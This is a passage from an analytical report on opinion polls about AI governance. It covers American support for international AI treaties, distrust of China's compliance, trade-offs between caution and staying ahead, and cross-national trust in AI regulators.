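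If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 24% of Americans want AGI slowed down but would rather keep full control than coordinate with other countries. They may want the United States to slow down alone, but the survey asked the two questions separately, so they may not have considered that.

Neither pollster mentioned cheating by other countries, so these near-ties don't necessarily reflect fear of it. The alternatives were to "act independently" and to keep "full control," which appeal to people who dislike foreign influence whether or not they expect other countries to keep their word. Voters seem less attached to being first. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. Some people may be willing to see their country slow down as long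 as it makes the decision itself.

An international body does better when a survey offers several alternatives to it than when the only alternative is the US government. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults on a panel run by the research organization RAND whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above." Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, and both were more popular than the US government or private firms.

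Most of the same people also cared about national rivalry. On a 10-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Sargent and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other attitudes and demographics, each extra point of concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above," but with no clear difference in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing the partnership.

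These results suggest that worry about China draws undecided people toward American institutions more than it drives people away from international ones. They don't show that the public would accept a treaty with China, because the question was about running AI systems rather than limiting them, and respondents had to decide for themselves which countries belonged to the partnership.

### A treaty on superintelligence

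Pollsters have asked about stopping superintelligence more often than about stopping it through a treaty. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of voters in a September poll agreed with the Sanders-Casar proposal for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The bill is domestic, so a voter could support it but reject a treaty, or refuse to support the bill unless China stopped too.

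The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The same respondents favored having international scientific organizations make decisions, but this preference doesn't show how many would accept inspectors in American data centers.

Fathom's 49% is therefore the closest available figure, but it is only a loose match, because AGI is less extreme than superintelligence and coordination could mean much less than a binding ban. Support for such a ban might be higher, because people find superintelligence more frightening, or lower, because a ban would take more control away from the United States.

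### Agreements with China

The clearest American figure on expected compliance comes from a poll by America's New Majority Project, a polling effort of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The project's summary gives no sample size or fieldwork dates, but the poll is probably from 2023 or 2024, because the summary treats the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a possible basis for future laws.

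In that poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. The share who did not trust it was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. The poll was taken well before the current arguments over a treaty.

The project also asked people twice whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or allow it, once before and once after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

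| Preferred US policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI quickly | 19% | 33% |

After respondents heard a warning about China, support for fast development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16. Half still wanted limits, even though the poll was run by a conservative group looking for arguments against them. The size of the shift is uncertain because the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. People who see the same question again right after a warning can guess which answer the pollster wants, and some will give it.

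The shift also concerned domestic limits, so someone might stop supporting them after thinking about China and still want a treaty that restrained both countries. The project did not report asking whether people would support such a treaty.

That leaves polls on support that don't measure trust in China, and a poll on trust in China that doesn't measure support. Combining them gives a rough idea of how many people hold both views. If 74% of Americans still distrust China's compliance, the smallest possible overlaps are:

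| Figure for support | Support an agreement and distrust China's compliance | As a share of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (treaty on large-scale AI) | At least 51% | At least 66% |
| 55% (shared safety standards) | At least 29% | At least 53% |
| 49% (coordination on AGI) | At least 23% | At least 47% |

On any of these figures, at least about half of the people who support an international agreement would not trust China to keep one. The calculation combines different samples from different years, and trust in China may have changed since then. It also doesn't explain why people hold both views. Some supporters may expect inspectors to catch China if it cheats, some may be thinking of an agreement that excludes China, and others may not have connected the two subjects.

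The table above can't show whether distrust reduces support. To find out, a pollster would have to compare support for a treaty among people who expect China to comply and people who don't, as pollsters did for Iran in 2015. If both groups supported the treaty equally, expected compliance would hardly matter.

A treaty can have broad public support even when it names a rival country. In Maryland's February 2026 survey, 79% of respondents and 81% of Republicans favored nuclear arms-control treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require extensive inspections. Slightly fewer respondents, 77%, favored a treaty on large-scale AI that named no rival. But Americans have had decades to get used to nuclear treaties with Russia, while the US has never had an AI treaty with China. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) describes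 fairly broad support in June 2025 for working with China on diplomatic issues, though that survey was not about AI.

### Do warnings about an arms race change minds?

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on cooperation with China. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The researchers randomly gave the others one of three short news articles:

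- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to keep its lead over China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk of war.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

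Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or a commitment to common safety standards.

Americans weakly agreed with both military investment and international cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one was almost no help in predicting their view of the other. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. These people may have wanted to negotiate from a position of strength, or to be safe if the talks failed.

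The articles had little effect. Only the one that quoted Musk made a detectable difference, lowering support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the decrease at 27% in one place and call it slight in another. A drop of 0.27 points on a five-point answer scale would fit both descriptions, but they don't express it that way. The Hawking article carried the same warning of war and had no clear effect, so the messenger may matter, or the Musk result may be partly due to chance.

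None of the articles detectably changed support for cooperation, including the one that warned of catastrophic war and the one that called for staying ahead of China. A single short article is a weak intervention, and in 2018 few Americans had used anything like today's AI. The articles also didn't address whether China would comply with an agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how reassurance or a warning about cheating would affect support.

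The same survey asked how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate. Each person considered three of five problems, and the average answers ranged from 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for making sure AI systems share human values. These are estimates of whether cooperation can happen rather than whether China would honor an agreement, but they are closer to expected compliance than what most AI polls measure. In the payoff game with invented numbers, a country needed 67% confidence in its rival to accept a treaty without inspectors and 29% to accept one with good inspectors. People who put China's reliability at 40% to 48% would have reason to refuse the treaty without inspectors and sign the one with good inspectors. Zhang and Dafoe reported the answers on likelihood and support separately, so their results don't show whether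 people reasoned that way.

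## How does concern about China change what people want?

Concern about China makes Americans less willing to slow AI down, but it has not produced a majority for racing ahead. Support for caution is overwhelming when a poll question doesn't mention that the United States might lose its lead, and probably closer to half when it does. Republicans and older people care most about the lead. Most people who are hostile to China would still like an economic deal with it.

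### Caution or the lead?

In May 2024 the polling firm Public First asked Americans to choose between two policies. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% wanted the country to stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, while 35% wanted it to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead."

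Voters in later polls were more cautious. Fox News (2025) asked registered voters that December what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Careful development to address risks was the choice of 80%, while 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might let China take the lead.

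Public First conducted the Politico Poll online with 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. On a question about a pause that didn't mention other countries, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

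| Poll | Cautious option | Stated cost of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, May 2024 | Responsible development | Slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | 35%, against 43% for the frontier |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | None | 80%, against 19% for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for the rules |
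| Politico, September 2026 | A pause | None | 48%, against 31% for continuing |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down | Possibly falling behind | Divided |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each question says the country would lose by being cautious. Fox mentioned China only as a reason to go fast. Voters could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway, so the 80% doesn't show how many would give up the lead.

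Mentioning China by itself seems to persuade few people to favor speed. In May 2026, Fox asked whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, without mentioning China. Balara reports that the result was again 80% to 19%. The two questions differ in other ways, so the match could be a coincidence.

Public First's question made caution sound much worse than Change Research's did. Its cautious option meant falling behind, and the word "letting" made this sound like a surrender. Change Research described falling behind only as a possibility. It also asked about rules rather than speed, and a voter may believe companies can follow strict rules and still move quickly.

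Public First's result is also closer than it looks, because about 22% of respondents didn't choose either side. Among those who did, the split was 55% to 45%. Only 1% of Fox's respondents said they didn't know.

Opinion may have changed as well. Between May 2023 and December 2025, the share of voters who told Fox they were extremely or very concerned about AI rose from 56% to 63%. But Change Research had already found majority support for stricter rules in March 2025, even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. That was only ten months after Public First's poll, so opinion would have had to change quickly to explain the difference, and wording seems more likely to explain most of it.

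The Politico Poll offers the best comparison because the same people answered both questions. Respondents favored a pause by 17 points when the choice was between its safety and the benefits of advanced AI, but they were divided when slowing down meant potentially falling behind a rival. America's New Majority Project found a similar drop in support for limits after a warning about China. However, the mention of a rival wasn't the only difference between the Politico questions. The pause option described today's AI as "good enough," which may have attracted people who are content with the tools they have.

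Roughly half of Americans would therefore probably accept some risk to the country's lead in return for more caution. Fewer might accept it if losing the lead were certain, but the only figure for that is the 35% from 2024.

### People who see the danger and still want to continue

In the Politico Poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% chose a pause. At least 15% of adults, or about a quarter of those who saw the risk, therefore saw it and did not choose a pause. This group includes anyone who saw the risk but was unsure about a pause, and the 26% who called the risk moderate may not have thought it likely enough to justify one.

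Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives the poll's results by 2024 vote. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, by 70% to 60%. The two groups differed more on what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Rivalry with China may be part of the reason, because Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep a lead over other countries. But they may also be following Trump, who has dismissed warnings about extinction.

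In 2024 Public First asked people to explain their choice in their own words. Two Republican men, both aged 55 to 64, gave nearly opposite answers. One thought other countries would set no limits and would overtake the United States if it set any. The other saw China as a threat but thought "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok." They disagreed about which danger the country could handle, as do many of the experts who argue about a treaty.

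Dupont and colleagues found that people who chose the frontier gave fairly similar reasons, mostly the danger of letting China or another country get ahead. People who chose responsible development gave a wider range, including ethics, deepfakes, racial bias and robots taking over. Politicians who want to defend speed can therefore rely on one argument, while those who want caution have to decide which worry to address.

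Many people want both to compete with China on AI and to regulate it, unless a poll makes them choose. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress in AI, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home.

When people rate each goal separately, far more of them give high importance to human control of AI than to competing with China. In the September AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, according to Fortune, while roughly eight in ten said the same about human control. So at least about three in ten adults rated human control as highly important but not competition with China. Labow reports that Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on human control but differed on competition with other countries.

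### Who cares most about the lead?

Age and party both make a large difference. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. A month earlier, YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters how important it was to win the AI race with China, in a poll for the conservative think tank American Compass (2026).

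| | Leading is extremely or very important (Pew) | Winning is very or somewhat important (American Compass) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 50% |
| Republicans | 54% | 64% |
| Democrats | 34% | 39% |
| Youngest adults | 26% | 31% |
| Older adults | 56% | 60% |

Pew's youngest group is aged 18 to 29 and its oldest is 65 and over. The nearest groups in the American Compass survey are Generation Z (born 1997 to 2006) and baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). That survey included only 122 members of Generation Z, so its figure for them could easily be off by 9 percentage points or more. Still, both polls found that roughly the same age group cares most.

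American Compass's summary gives the overall figure as 54%, but the answers in its chart add up to 50% (32% "very important" and 18% "somewhat important"). Its main text also describes an even split.

Another 25% rejected the idea of a race and chose the answer that everyone benefits from technological progress. Thirty-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Generation Z gave this answer. Not everyone who chose it necessarily supports caution, since someone who thinks everyone gains from progress may want more of it.

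Other surveys make the public sound more committed to the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives "a resounding yes" as the answer to whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. Its evidence includes the 72% who rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) are compatible with that, because 77% called leadership at least "somewhat important." But that total includes 34% who chose "somewhat important" and only 22% who chose "extremely important." Most Americans would like their country to lead, but far fewer seem to consider it vital.

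Republicans and Democrats differ in how they expect a loss of American power to affect them, which may help explain these results. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that most Republicans thought their own lives would get worse if China surpassed the United States in power and influence, while most Democrats thought theirs would not. Millennials and Generation Z were also more ambivalent about American power than older people. A warning about losing the lead gives people little reason to change their minds about AI if they don't expect the loss to hurt them.

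Older voters' caution about AI may depend on whether a poll mentions China. In Fox's May 2026 poll, which didn't mention China, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of voters under 30. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in Fox's December 2025 poll, which did mention China, older voters were more inclined toward speed than younger ones. The mention of China may explain the reversal, since older people care most about leading, but the questions differed in too many other ways for us to be sure. Majorities of both age groups chose caution in both polls.

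### Is there a lead to lose?

The race argument assumes that the United States is ahead in developing AI, but only 12% of Americans thought so in Pew's June survey. 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Chinese companies are some months behind the leading American ones, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty.

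Beliefs about which country leads make the trade-off polls harder to interpret. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may choose caution because they see no lead to protect, but someone else with the same belief may think the United States has no time to spare. None of the pollsters who asked about giving up the lead reported the answers separately for people who thought the United States was ahead.

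Republicans care more than Democrats about leading, but they are also more likely to say the United States is ahead (17% to 9%) and less likely to say China is (30% to 43%). Pew's results therefore suggest that Republicans' concern about the race doesn't come from a belief that China is ahead. They don't show whether people who hold that belief are more or less willing to slow down.

### Hostility to China and willingness to deal

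People hostile to China are usually still open to agreements with it. American Compass asked voters what President Trump should do at a meeting with President Xi in Beijing the following week. 66% wanted him to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies, and 22% weren't sure.

American Compass also identified a group of "strong hawks," the 39% of voters who called China a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment in the United States and opposed selling AI chips to China. They too preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%. The group included about 390 people, so the 31-point gap is too large to be due to chance. American Compass wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China and reduce economic ties, so it had no incentive to find this result.

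The wording probably raised support for the deal, because voters had no option to keep relations as they were and "further separate our two economies" sounds expensive. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens later that month, found that only 35% wanted a closer relationship with China, though this was still more than the 15% who wanted a more distant one. About half chose neither.

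Some people want a trade deal with China but don't trust it with technology. In the American Compass survey, 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, and another 33% would sell only less advanced ones. At least 24% must have wanted both an economic deal and a complete ban on chip sales. 70% said that the Chinese Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so helping one can help the other. At least 36% must have held that view and still wanted the deal.

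American Compass asked people who wanted a full or partial chip ban which of three arguments for it they found most compelling. Only 17% or 18% of each group chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Among those who wanted a full ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and should therefore be kept from China.

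Someone with this view could favor a treaty that restrained China, because it would address the danger they care about. They could also reject one if they thought China would break it, as most Americans expect. The survey question was only about an economic deal, which might bring cheaper goods or more exports, while an AI treaty would require both countries to give something up. The results therefore show that people hostile to China can still support an agreement with it, but not that hawks would accept limits on AI.

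### Whom do people worried about China want in charge?

The RAND survey in which multinational and public-private partnerships outscored the US government also shows how concern about China relates to the kind of institution people would trust with advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues weighted their sample of 2,000 adults to match the US population and asked three questions about attitudes, with answers from 0 to 10:

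- How important is it that a responsible entity monitors and oversees the most capable AI systems? 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.
- How important is it that the United States is the world leader in AI? 37% answered 10.
- How concerned would you be if China was the world leader in AI? 38% answered 10.

When asked whom they would trust most to run advanced AI, respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above."

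To see which attitudes went with which choice, the researchers used a **multinomial logit**, a statistical model for choices among several options that have no natural order. The model takes one answer as a baseline, here "none of the above." For each other answer k, it estimates

ln(P(k) / P(none)) = a + b₁ × monitoring + b₂ × US leadership + b₃ × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

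P(k) is the probability that a person chooses answer k, and the ratio P(k) / P(none) is the odds of choosing it over the baseline. Each answer has its own set of coefficients. Because the left side is a logarithm, a higher rating multiplies the odds:

change in odds = e^(coefficient × change in rating)

The coefficient for concern about China on choosing the US government is 0.135, so moving from 1 to 10 on that question multiplies the odds by e^(0.135 × 9), or about 3.4. The coefficient for monitoring on choosing a multinational partnership is 0.208, so the same 9-point change multiplies the odds by about 6.5. Over the full scale from 0 to 10, the factors would be about 3.9 and 8.0.

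The table converts the coefficients for the four main institutions in the same way. A number below 1 means the odds fall.

| Odds of choosing it over "none of the above" when a rating rises from 1 to 10 | Importance of monitoring | Importance of US leadership | Concern about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 6.5 | × 4.3 | No clear effect |
| Public-private partnership | No clear effect | × 9.5 | No clear effect |
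| US government | × 2.7 | × 8.0 | × 3.4 |
| Private firms | × 0.4 | × 4.7 | × 2.6 |

People who are more worried about China are more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while people who care more about monitoring lean most strongly toward a multinational partnership. These are correlations, so making someone more worried about China might not change their choice. The model tests 60 coefficients, so about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The link between concern about China and choosing private firms only just passes that threshold, while the link with choosing the US government is stronger.

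It would be easy to conclude from the table that concern about China costs international bodies nothing. But the model compares each institution only with "none of the above," and a multinational partnership can lose support to the US government without losing any to the baseline. The published coefficients can be used to predict the answers of a particular kind of person. Take a woman from Generation X with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999, who rates both monitoring and US leadership at 8:

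| Predicted answer | Concern about China at 1 | Concern about China at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 50% | 30% |
| None of the above | 25% | 22% |
| Public-private partnership | 16% | 22% |
| US government | 6% | 17% |
| Private firms | 4% | 9% |

Her predicted support for the multinational partnership falls by 20 points, but about half of that drop depends on a coefficient of −0.046, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the coefficient were exactly zero, her support would still fall from 51% to 40% because the other institutions become more attractive. Concern about China therefore probably reduces support for international bodies somewhat, but the partnership remains her most likely choice even when her concern is at its highest.

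Sargent and colleagues suggest that the United States may need to address its wider tensions with China before the public will accept governance by foreign or international institutions. RAND's earlier report on the same survey found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. This supports the idea that concern about China has little to do with AI itself. If so, teaching people about AI would probably do little to reduce that concern.

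### What does "none of the above" mean?

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above," the most common answer, as a way of giving no opinion, and some evidence supports this. The list had no "don't know" option, so people who were unsure had few other ways to say so. People who cared more about US leadership were also more likely to choose every other answer, even a foreign government, which would make sense if people with weaker views tended to choose "none of the above."

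But the question asked whom people would trust most, so someone who trusts nobody on the list would also naturally choose "none of the above." That person could still want AI monitored, since "no oversight necessary" was a separate option. Many Americans give similar answers in other polls, such as the 17% in Navigator's who trusted none of the regulators listed.

The coefficients for monitoring don't establish whether people chose "none of the above" out of distrust or lack of interest. People who wanted more monitoring were more likely to choose "none of the above" over private firms, which looks like distrust of the companies. But they were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above," so many of those who named no institution may have cared less about the subject.

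The majority for the two partnerships counts only people who picked an arrangement, and the largest group of respondents picked none. The study's main conclusion therefore depends partly on why they didn't. If they are undecided, a well-designed international body might win many of them over. If they distrust every institution on the list, support for the partnerships is considerably weaker than it looks, and reassurance about China alone would not be enough to raise it.

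## Is the pattern the same outside the United States?

The American pattern appears in a few other countries, but it is not typical. In most countries Pew has surveyed, more people trust their own country to regulate AI than distrust it, even in some places where worry about AI is high. People in different countries also distrust different foreign powers. Americans have little faith in China, while many people elsewhere have little faith in the United States, and some distrust both.

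### Who trusts their own country?

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers Pew's surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries from January to April 2025, along with surveys of Americans that spring. Interviewers asked how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own country and 32% had little or none. Americans were split, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not.

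The table gives results for 14 of the 25 countries, using detailed figures from Pew Research Center (2025). "Concerned" means more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| | Concerned | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Australia | 49% | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% |
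| Brazil | 48% | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Greece | 47% | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Mexico | 35% | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| France | 35% | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
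| India | 19% | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |

In only five of the 25 countries did more people distrust than trust their own country to regulate AI: the United States, Italy, Greece, Brazil and Argentina. About half of adults in the first four were also mainly concerned about AI, so Italy, Greece and Brazil have something like the American mix of worry and distrust. Australians and Canadians were nearly as worried, but about two-thirds of them trusted their own country to regulate AI.

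These figures probably flatter governments, in the United States and elsewhere, because Pew asked people about their country rather than its government.

The 89% of Indians who trust their country to regulate AI are also weak evidence of support for any AI policy. Only 46% of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI, so at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they did not report having heard of. They were presumably expressing general confidence in India. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people, as they are in the United States.

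### Are optimists more trusting?

Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group trusted their country, compared with 16% of the concerned group. The figures were 78% and 56% in Germany, and 81% and 69% in Indonesia. Pew could not make the same comparison for Americans because it asked one sample about trust in March and another about their feelings toward AI in June.

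Worry and distrust therefore tend to go together, but worried people don't always distrust the regulator. In Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Israel and the Netherlands, most people who were mainly concerned about AI still trusted their own country to regulate it. People in these countries who ask for AI rules often expect their government to do the job.

Across all 25 countries, those where a larger share of people were mainly concerned tended to have a smaller share who trusted their own country, with a correlation of about −0.5. Without two outliers, India and Greece, the correlation is about −0.35, which could be due to chance with so few countries.

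Gallup and Pew give different impressions of how worried the world is about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited outnumbered those who were mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea. But Pew asked about AI in daily life and let people say they were equally excited and concerned, which was the most common answer in 15 countries. The two polls also covered different sets of countries, so the contrast doesn't show that opinion improved. Both organizations find more worry in richer countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*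 (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income ones.

### Which country is the rival?

When Americans are asked about a rival in AI, the rival is usually China, but Mexicans and Turks trust the United States less than China. In Pew's 2025 survey, 24% of Mexicans trusted the United States to regulate AI and 38% trusted China. In Turkey, the figures were 23% and 32%. Indonesians and South Africans also trusted China more, though at least half of respondents in both countries trusted each power.

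These judgments vary greatly with a country's income. The table groups the 24 countries outside the United States by World Bank income category and gives the median for each group.

| Trust to regulate AI | 15 high-income countries | 9 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 54% |
| European Union | 54% | 42% |
| United States | 35% | 50% |
| China | 22% | 39% |

People in richer countries trust their own country about as much as people in middle-income countries do, but they trust the United States and China much less. But the middle-income group is very mixed. It includes Nigeria, where 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China, as well as Turkey and Mexico.

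People in countries that are military allies of the United States don't necessarily trust it to regulate AI. In the 12 other NATO members in the survey, the median share who did was only about a third, and the share ranged from 21% in France to 56% in Hungary. The median for China in those countries was about a quarter. Most Europeans distrust both powers, and they usually trust China somewhat less. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be a deal between two governments that few people in France trust to regulate the technology.

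People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI largely follows their overall opinion of that power. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Trust also varies with ideology. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. Age makes more difference to views of China. In Spain, 54% of younger people trusted China, compared with 21% of older people. A change of government in Washington could therefore change how much people abroad trust the United States to regulate AI, even if its rules stayed the same.

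### Has China overtaken the United States?

Pew's 2026 survey seemed to show a large shift toward China. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries from February to June. Across seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China most.

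None of those places was in the 2025 survey, so comparing the two years mostly means comparing different countries. The trust question also covered only 12 countries and territories, according to CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). The Chinese state owns CGTN, and the headline makes the result sound more global than it was. China's lead in the places listed may be real, but it doesn't show that the world now prefers China as a regulator.

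There is better evidence that China's general reputation has improved. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said favorable views of China had risen over the past year in many middle-income countries, which probably affected the answers about AI. Pew also asked more broadly about China and the United States, interviewing 42,151 people in 36 countries from February 8 to May 13, 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (Razdan, 2026) reports that just 23% of respondents had confidence in President Trump to do the right thing in world affairs.

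Pew asked whether the United States and China are reliable partners. This comes closer to measuring whether people expect a country to comply with a treaty than asking about trust in its AI regulation does. Asia Times reports that 81% of Filipinos called the United States reliable and 42% called China reliable, while in Pakistan 84% called China reliable and 36% called the United States reliable. At least about a fifth of people in each country must therefore have called both reliable. The United States kept its overall advantage in only six countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, all of which have had territorial disputes or other tensions with China or its ally North Korea.

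People who call a country a reliable partner may be thinking of trade, loans or military protection rather than whether it would keep an AI treaty. But the results suggest that Pakistanis and Filipinos would worry about different countries cheating.

Other polling is less favorable to China. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a September survey in which trust in both countries fell.

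### Who leads, and whose AI do people trust?

Believing that a country leads in AI doesn't make people trust its products. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, June 2026) reported a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Respondents in 11 of those countries regarded China as the leader. At least 40% of people in Britain, Canada and France thought China was ahead of the United States, and only 23% of Germans thought the United States was ahead.

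Public First also calculated net trust in each country's AI models, which is the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them. Net trust was +22 for Japan's models, +16 for the United States' and −8 for China's. American models scored well above Chinese ones, even though Pew found that few people in Europe trust the United States to regulate AI. Trusting a chatbot to be safe is different from trusting the government of the country it comes from.

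Public First and Pew Research Center got conflicting results in the United States. In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans thought the United States was ahead and 24% thought China was. Pew's figures from the same month were 12% and 36%. Pew let people answer "about equally advanced" or "not sure," and half of them did. That could explain why so few chose the United States, if many uncertain people name their own country when a poll makes it harder to avoid choosing, but it doesn't explain why more people chose China. The polls may also have differed in their samples or in what they asked people to compare. Until someone repeats the questions side by side, neither result is a safe basis for claims about what Americans believe.

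The Next Web reports that more than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. This resembles the American preference for keeping control of AI policy, but it concerns data rather than treaties, so a person could hold this view and still support international safety limits.

### Does distrust of a great power make people want military AI?

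If distrust of rivals drives an arms race, people who distrust China or Russia should be more supportive of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested a version of this idea. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

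Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers averaged the ratings and compared them with several attitudes:

- **Trust in major powers** was how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.
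- **Confidence in the international order** was the average of three answers, on whether rules and cooperation help secure peace, whether common rules have made the world more prosperous, and whether the order can manage global crises.
- **Hawkishness** was the average of four answers about war and military strength.

The researchers also asked about AI's benefits and risks to society, and about moral opposition to machines that kill without human control. Their statistical model estimates how much support changes when one attitude rises by a point and the others stay the same. Multiplying that estimate by six gives the predicted difference in support between people at the bottom and top of a seven-point scale.

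| Attitude | Change per point | Difference from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has benefits | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| AI has risks | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 | −0.1 |

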